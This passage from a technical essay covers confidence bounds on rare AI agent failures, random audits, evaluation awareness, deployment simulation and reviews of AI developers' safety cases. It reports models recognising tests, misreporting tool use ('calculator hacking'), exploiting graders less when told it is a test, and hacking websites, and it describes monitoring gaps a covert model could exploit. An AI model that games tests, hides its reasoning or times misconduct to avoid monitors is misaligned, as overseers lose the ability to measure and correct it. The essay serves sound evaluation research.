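For 3,000 clean records, this is 0.125% if s is 80% and 0.2% if s is 50%.

The developer has to measure s, the share of deletions the judge catches. Suppose the judge reads 20 records known to contain a deletion and catches all of them. Then s is at least 83%, with 97.5% confidence. If the judge finds no deletions in a random sample of 3,000 records, and the developer uses 97.5% confidence for that sample too, the deletion rate in real use is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence overall. This bound is valid only if the 20 deletions are as hard to spot as those in real use.

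A judge's overall accuracy can't be used in place of s. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna label sessions as successes or failures, and its failure labels were 81.56% accurate. If one run in 1,000 is a failure, a judge that never reports a failure is 99.9% accurate, but its s is zero.

A judge may also do worse on some kinds of run than on others. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three automatic judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. These figures are for successes, so they aren't values of s, and length may not be the only cause. But a developer who measured s on short runs would have little reason to trust that value for an agent that works for hours.

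People can correct a judge's failure rate by checking a random sample of its decisions. In the simplest version, the judge reads every record, and people check records drawn with equal probability. The corrected estimate is the judge's failure rate over all records, plus the people's failure rate in the sample minus the judge's rate in the same sample. If the judge reports failures in 2% of all records, and in the sample people find 2.5% and the judge finds 2.1%, the estimate is 2.4%.

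Ameur and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased even when the judge is poor, provided the evaluator sets each record's chance of selection. A poor judge does make the estimate less precise. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the judge with a single pair of error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, while random audits kept it below 0.3 points. In the simulations of *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), results remained valid when the judges were biased, made highly correlated errors or all failed on the same 8% of cases.

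This helps less with very rare failures. If the judge reports no failures and people find none in m random records, the bound on the failure rate that doesn't rely on the judge is still 3/m.

### Conditions on the records and the draw

The records have to be complete. If a share x of runs is missing, all of those runs could be failures, so the bound from m clean records rises from about 3/m to about 3/m + x. With 1% of runs missing, 3,000 clean records give a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The missing runs may well fail more often than the recorded ones, for example if a deletion crashes the software that keeps the log.

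Random checks can also catch only failures that are visible in the record. A deletion that takes effect a week later on an outside service may not appear in the record at all. For failures that don't appear, s is zero, and a larger sample does not help.

The agent must be unable to predict or influence the draw. The developer should draw the sample after the runs have finished, using a proper random source, because an agent could learn a pattern such as every hundredth run. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, prove that the decision to audit must stay hidden until the agent has committed to its action. If it leaks earlier, the audit can understate the failure rate by up to

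(1 − e) × A,

where e is the share of runs audited and A is the agent's advantage in telling audited runs from others. If the developer audits 20% of runs and the agent can always tell which, the understatement can reach 80 percentage points.

Auditing more runs does not solve the problem, because the margin of error around the wrong value shrinks along with the bias. An audit after the run can't leak in this way, and Zhu and colleagues recommend it wherever it measures the same thing as a check during the run. But if privacy rules forbid keeping the material the judge needs, someone has to do the check during the run.

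The developer must also report every sample. Drawing new samples until one shows no failures has the same problem as reusing a test until some version passes.

### Past use, earlier harm and rare failures

A random audit covers only the runs the developer drew the sample from. The agent could change the next day, as in Singh's example of a system that changes after certification, so a claim about later use needs continued monitoring or a further assumption. A new random sample each month gives a valid bound for that month.

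The result also comes after any harm. When the developer learns that at most 0.1% of a million runs deleted data, up to 1,000 deletions may already have happened. A limited release reduces the damage. If a pilot has only 10,000 runs, 3,000 clean records mean that at most eight runs deleted data. But pilot customers may give the agent different work from what later customers give it, and the agent may recognise that it is in a pilot.

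Ruling out very rare failures takes a lot of inspection time. A person who needs five minutes per record takes 250 hours to inspect 3,000. Bounding the failure rate at one in ten million requires 30 million clean records, or 2.5 million hours. A language model can read far more records, but the developer then has to divide the bound by s.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Singh compares an attacker who waits for certification with the "defeat devices" that let some cars meet emissions limits in tests while exceeding them in normal driving. The best-known case is Volkswagen's. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a standard pattern of speeds.

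In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published road emissions measurements for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They had driven three diesel cars on five routes with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the same cars were well within the limit, at 0.022 grams per kilometre for the Jetta and 0.016 for the Passat. The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so road driving alone didn't explain the difference.

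In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced their effect at other times. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen admitted using the software.

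Repeating the laboratory test 1,000 times would only have measured the Jetta's 0.022 grams more precisely. A few drives revealed the problem because the software did not treat them as tests. The engineers had not chosen cars or journeys at random, so their results did not bound emissions for all Volkswagens on the road, but the emissions they measured were so far above the limit that they didn't need a bound to show that something was wrong. Their measurements also came late, because Volkswagen had been selling these cars in the United States since 2008.

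### Random checks as a deterrent

Random checks can also prevent violations if the people responsible know about them in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory of situations where an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is keeping to an agreement, such as an arms control treaty.

Suppose a violation gains b if nobody detects it and costs c if the inspector does, while compliance brings neither. If the inspector checks with probability f, a violation brings on average

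(1 − f)b − fc.

This is zero or less when f is at least b/(b + c). If the penalty is nine times the gain, checking 10% of cases is enough.

It helps if the inspector can publicly commit to this rate. Without that commitment, an inspector who expects compliance has no reason to pay for checks, and without checks a violation becomes worthwhile. In the resulting equilibrium, both sides act at random and some violations occur. With a binding rate slightly above b/(b + c), compliance is always the better choice. The inspector announces only the rate and keeps the choice of cases secret.

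The timing of checks matters too. In an early model by Melvin Dresher, an inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the other side can violate the agreement at most once. If the inspector always inspects in the first period, the other side can safely violate in the second. If the inspector gains as much from catching a violation as it loses from missing one, its best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. Drawing records after the runs avoids this problem, because every run can still be selected until the developer makes the draw.

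An audit of 3,000 records from a million has a 0.3% chance of finding any given deletion. To deter a single deletion, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain. But if someone deleted 1,000 records, the audit would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Deterrence works on people and companies with something to lose, and an AI agent may not respond to penalties the same way, but the 3/m bound doesn't depend on deterrence.

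### How secret tests change what developers prepare for

A developer who knows the test in advance can concentrate on it. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds a model, and the evaluator scores it. Neither side knows every task that matters to society.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret set, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never considered. This benefit depends on the developer's beliefs, because a developer who expects a narrow range of tasks will still prepare only for those.

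A score based on one task is very noisy. If scores have variance σ² across tasks, the average over k random tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, as long as k is a small part of the set. If the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, the typical error is 30 points with one task and 3 points with 100.

Using more tasks in each round also reveals more about the secret set. In the model, the upper limit on the resulting loss to society is proportional to kt/(kt + F), where k is the number of tasks revealed per round, t the number of rounds, and F the number of tasks that matter. If F is 400 and k is 20, the limit is 5% of its maximum after one round and 50% after 20 rounds. Truong and colleagues simulated the game with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The loss kept growing when the evaluator's task set stayed biased, but it peaked and then fell when the evaluator kept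 finding gaps and adding tasks to fill them.

Tests drawn at random from real use reduce this problem, because a developer who learns what the tests contain learns what customers do. But dangerous situations that are rare in real use will also be rare in these tests, so developers still need some tests designed for those situations.

### Tests built from past conversations

Real use can also provide tests before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write another. A grader then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5 models.

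This greatly reduced how often a model could recognise a test. Asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of traditional tests. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in tests for scheming. The small differences between the rates for real and simulated conversations set only a lower limit on the distinguishing advantage.

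According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, though they were better than that assumption where rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and less to changes in what users asked.

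If the developer got 10,000 clean runs from such a simulation, and the simulation understated deletions by the same factor, the bound for real use would be 0.63% instead of 0.03%.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 randomly sampled items from real use for new kinds of misalignment and found none. With a perfect judge, the 3/m rule would exclude any one kind more common than about 0.0004%. Their threshold was seven times higher, at 0.0029%, because they allowed for up to ten new kinds and assumed only that the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is limited to one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the search would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

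Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent use the real ones could cause the deletions the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. When another model compared real and simulated runs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model also had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

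Anthropic also used records from its coding agent, Claude Code, in one of its tests for destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview. For developers without suitable records, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes a way to improve invented scenarios. The simulator drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model suggests how to make them more realistic, and the test continues with the most convincing one. This method compared favourably with using the same computing power for more attempts.

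Privacy limits which conversations a developer can use. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. It also left out temporary chats, business customers' conversations, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the main forecasts don't cover these uses. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

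Outside auditors usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions for ordinary chat were often within a factor of three of the real rates. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so an outside auditor could learn little from it about how often an agent deletes data.

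## Writing the confidence statement

To use a statement such as "at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence", a customer or regulator also needs to know which behaviour the developer means, which runs the figure covers and what the developer had to assume. These answers change with each correction, so the developer should make the corrections in order and record what each one depends on.

Suppose the developer verified every reset, so nothing carried over between runs. The fifth version passed. The developer had decided beforehand to run at most five rounds, and learned only that the first four versions had failed.

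### From 0.03% to 1.2%

| Step | Upper bound | Kind of step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count 10,000 clean runs | 0.03% | Theorem | Nothing more, for the average failure rate during these runs |
| Correct for 20 repeats of each scenario | 0.43% | Approximation | A correlation of 0.7 between repeats, assumed from studies of other tasks |
| Correct for five rounds | 0.66% | Theorem, applied to an approximate number of tests | The limit of five rounds, and the developer seeing only a pass or a fail |
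| Discount recognised tests | 1.2% | Assumption | The agent recognising 43% of scenarios, and behaving in the rest as it does in real use |

The design effect, which measures how much repeats overlap, reduces the 10,000 runs to about 699 independent tests. Allowing for five chances to pass raises the numerator of the bound from 3 to ln(5/0.05), or about 4.6. Dividing the resulting bound by 0.57, the share of scenarios the agent doesn't recognise, gives 1.2%. Together, the corrections multiply the original bound by about 39.

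The last step assumes that the agent recognises either all 20 repeats of a scenario or none. If it instead recognised or missed each run separately, about 11 repeats of every scenario would go unrecognised. These would provide almost as much information as all 20, and the bound would be only about 0.7%.

The correlation of 0.7 is also open to challenge. A developer who doesn't want to defend it can count each scenario once. The bounds are then 0.6% before the other corrections, 0.9% after five rounds and 1.6% after the discount for recognition.

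The 43% is a stand-in, because nobody has measured how often this agent recognises these scenarios. It comes from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a different model in different tests. It includes only transcripts in which awareness seemed to affect a choice, for better or worse, so it may leave out tests that the model recognised without visible effect. If the developer's agent recognised 95% of scenarios and never failed in those, the bound would be 13%. If it recognised 43% but recognition only halved its failure rate, the bound would be 0.8%.

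The developer could then write:

> With 95% confidence, version 5 of the agent deletes data without permission in at most 1.2% of runs when a fresh copy works on tasks from the same source as our 500 test scenarios. This bound assumes that the correlation between repeats is 0.7, and that the agent recognises at most 43% of the scenarios as tests and behaves in the others as it does in real use. We tried five versions and learned only whether each one passed.

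The 95% accounts for chance in the test results but not for possible errors in the 0.7 or the 43%, so the developer should also publish the bound for other plausible values.

### Adding a random audit

Suppose customers have also used version 5 in a pilot. The developer draws 3,000 of their runs at random, and a judge that catches 80% of deletions finds none. The audit formula divides 3 by the product of the number of runs and the judge's detection rate, which gives an upper bound of 3 / (3,000 × 0.8), or 0.125%. This bound applies only to the pilot runs, but it does not depend on any assumption about what the agent recognises.

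The product of 1.2% and 0.125%, which is 0.0015%, is not a valid bound, because both figures are upper limits on how often deletions happen and one deletion is enough to cause harm. Multiplication would make sense if the figures were the probabilities of two independent events that both had to happen before a customer lost data. An agent that deletes data in 0.1% of runs is within both limits, although its failure rate is about 67 times the product. If the assumptions behind the two figures hold, this agent has about a 6% chance of producing both clean results.

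The developer can multiply the probabilities of the two clean results at a given failure rate, provided the results are independent and the rate is the same in both settings. The tests then count as about 399 independent runs and the audit as 2,400. Pooling them would lower the bound only from 0.125% to 0.11%, before any correction for the five rounds. That correction raises the pooled bound to 0.16%, which is worse than the bound from the audit alone. The audit needs no such correction if the developer has drawn only one sample and did not use it to choose the version.

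The developer should therefore report the two figures separately. For both to hold with 95% confidence overall, each must be calculated at 97.5% confidence, which raises them to 1.3% and 0.15%. The audit is the better evidence for the pilot runs. The developer has to argue that one of the two figures still applies to new customers with different tasks.

### Which calculation survives each kind of adaptation

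The statement would have to change if the developer could not rule out carry-over or had read the failed scenarios. The table shows what the developer can still calculate in each case.

| Route of adaptation | What fails | What survives | Runs the surviving bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers earlier runs | 3/n as a bound for fresh copies or later runs | The clean-run bound on the average conditional failure rate | The test runs themselves |
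| | | The bound that counts each group of runs between verified resets as one unit | New groups of the same length |
| Earlier runs leave traces in the surroundings | The same, even if the developer erases the agent's memory | The same two bounds, if each reset includes the surroundings | The same runs |
| The agent recognises tests | 3/n as a bound for real use | 3/n | Further tests of the same kind |
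| | | 3/(nu), if the developer can defend a value for u, the unrecognised share | Real use |
| The developer retrains the agent or chooses between versions | 3/n for the version that passed | ln(k/a)/n after k rounds, with error probability a, if the developer saw only passes and fails | New scenarios of the same kind |
| | | 3/n on scenarios the developer has never used | New scenarios of the same kind |

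The random audit survives all four, but only for runs that have already happened.

### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

Developers of leading models rarely express their confidence as a single bound. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that the model could cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) only if it was very good at stealth and also had a basic awareness of its situation. Tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

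Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the main claim was broader than the evidence. DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument concerned only harm through scheming. It did not define severe harm. It limited the case to internal use without specifying whether that meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The tests mostly examined the model by itself in single sessions, although a deployed system might have memory and other tools.

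Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers estimated that about three of the tests were truly distinct. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two gave weak evidence against it.

They did not calculate an overall probability because they considered the necessary likelihoods too subjective and the evidence too interdependent. The main dispute was whether the results would carry over to real use. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the tested behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. Leaving out an overall probability is reasonable when the weakest step has no good estimate. A number can still be useful if the developer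 labels the steps, because a reader who doubts the 43% can put in another value.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Failure rates near one in a billion

The reviewers' most general objection was that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate rates that low by testing a system only from the outside. Engineers had made the same argument about conventional software in 1993.

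In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from one program in which each repair had lowered the failure rate. The trend implied that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

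Engineers also can't reach the target by multiplying the failure rates of separate programs, unless they already know that the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and cause a system failure only when at least two fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be from zero to about 1%. Testing can't establish independence, because a rate of joint failure high enough to invalidate the calculation might still produce no joint failure in 100 years.

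Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, instead calculated the probability of future success. If an assessor starts with no useful information and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a test with no failures, the system has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same formula, after 10,000 clean runs the developer's agent would have an even chance of completing another 10,000 without a deletion and about a 1% chance of completing a million. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. To be more confident, the assessor must have had good reason to trust the system before the test. In one example, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure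 must essentially have believed at the start that the system could run that long.

Less demanding targets can be practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that, under certain assumptions, 4.61 million passed tests support a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence. A simple setup ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so one core could finish in about four hours. But those tests were for small embedded programs. Under the assumptions behind the 1.2%, the developer would need about eight billion different scenarios to claim a failure rate of one in a billion.

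Whether one in a billion is the right target depends on the harm and the unit. Aviation uses it for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also note that a moderately reliable surgical robot could improve on human surgeons. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did not say whether their figure was per hour, per task or per year. At one failure per billion runs, an agent that people run a billion times a day would fail about once a day.

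### Combining tests with other evidence

The usual reply is that tests are only one of several lines of evidence. For harms too rare for any practical benchmark, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Anthropic took a similar approach in its risk report of 14 August 2026, which covered the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

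Such ratings are hard to check. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and that Anthropic changed its February rating to "low" after the fact. Exact counts also need context. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which models hacked real websites, a rate of about 0.002%. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the review covered. Until Anthropic answers, the rate is weak evidence about other runs.

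Anthropic's argument relies on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that widespread severe misalignment would probably have shown up, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness weakens its alignment assessments, but only partly. thezvi objects that awareness would weaken them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned.

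The objection correctly focuses on how often a dangerous model would pass. Redwood Research describes Anthropic's earlier argument that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview. If "probably" means 90%, a clean assessment can favour safety by at most 10 to 1. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of recognising and passing every test, the limit would be 2 to 1.

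An experiment in the August report shows that the effect of recognition can change with training. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit the way its tasks were graded. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the trained model exploited the grading significantly less when the setup was described as a test for that behavior. The same description made no significant difference to the model before that training.

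### Testing whether the lines of evidence are independent

Other evidence can make up for weak tests only if it does not fail for the same reason. Anthropic says that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. A model with these abilities might hide its aims in tests, leave them out of its written reasoning and act only when monitors were unlikely to notice.

Part of the case for Anthropic's safeguards resembles the argument for repeated testing. As thezvi summarises it, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. But as with repeated tests, if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide all such thoughts from the monitors, the chance of missing every one is at least 5%, however often they occur.

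The monitoring itself has gaps, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of them. Anthropic checks most internal use that involves extended reasoning but only 0.02% of all traffic, and not consistently. At that rate, a million items would get 200 checks, enough for a bound of 1.5% at best. A filter that reduces false alarms about 185-fold also discarded most of the real problems in two cases. If the filter discards them at random, the loss mainly lowers the detection rate, but a consistent blind spot could hide one kind of misconduct completely. thezvi suggests giving every output a small random chance of review.

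Using AI to check AI can create another shared weakness, because related models may have similar blind spots. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, for example, monitor Anthropic's internal models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar risk at DeepMind, where a misaligned model could weaken the software that later tests its successors. How much of a safeguard testers have examined also matters. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

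Some evidence, such as readings of a model's internal activity, has less in common with behavioural tests. Access limits can reduce harm even if every test is wrong. But Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long clean test increases confidence, though not dramatically. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their target, and the assessor started with no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11 in 12. This is useful support for a moderate claim, but far too little for a claim of one in a billion.

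The developer can check for shared weaknesses by asking, for each pair of lines of evidence, what single fact would make both wrong. For example, if the same software looks for deletions in both the tests and the random audit, a kind of deletion it can't detect would leave the 10,000 test runs and the 3,000 customer records looking clean. The developer could then find such deletions by having people check some of the records another way, such as by comparing customers' files with backups.
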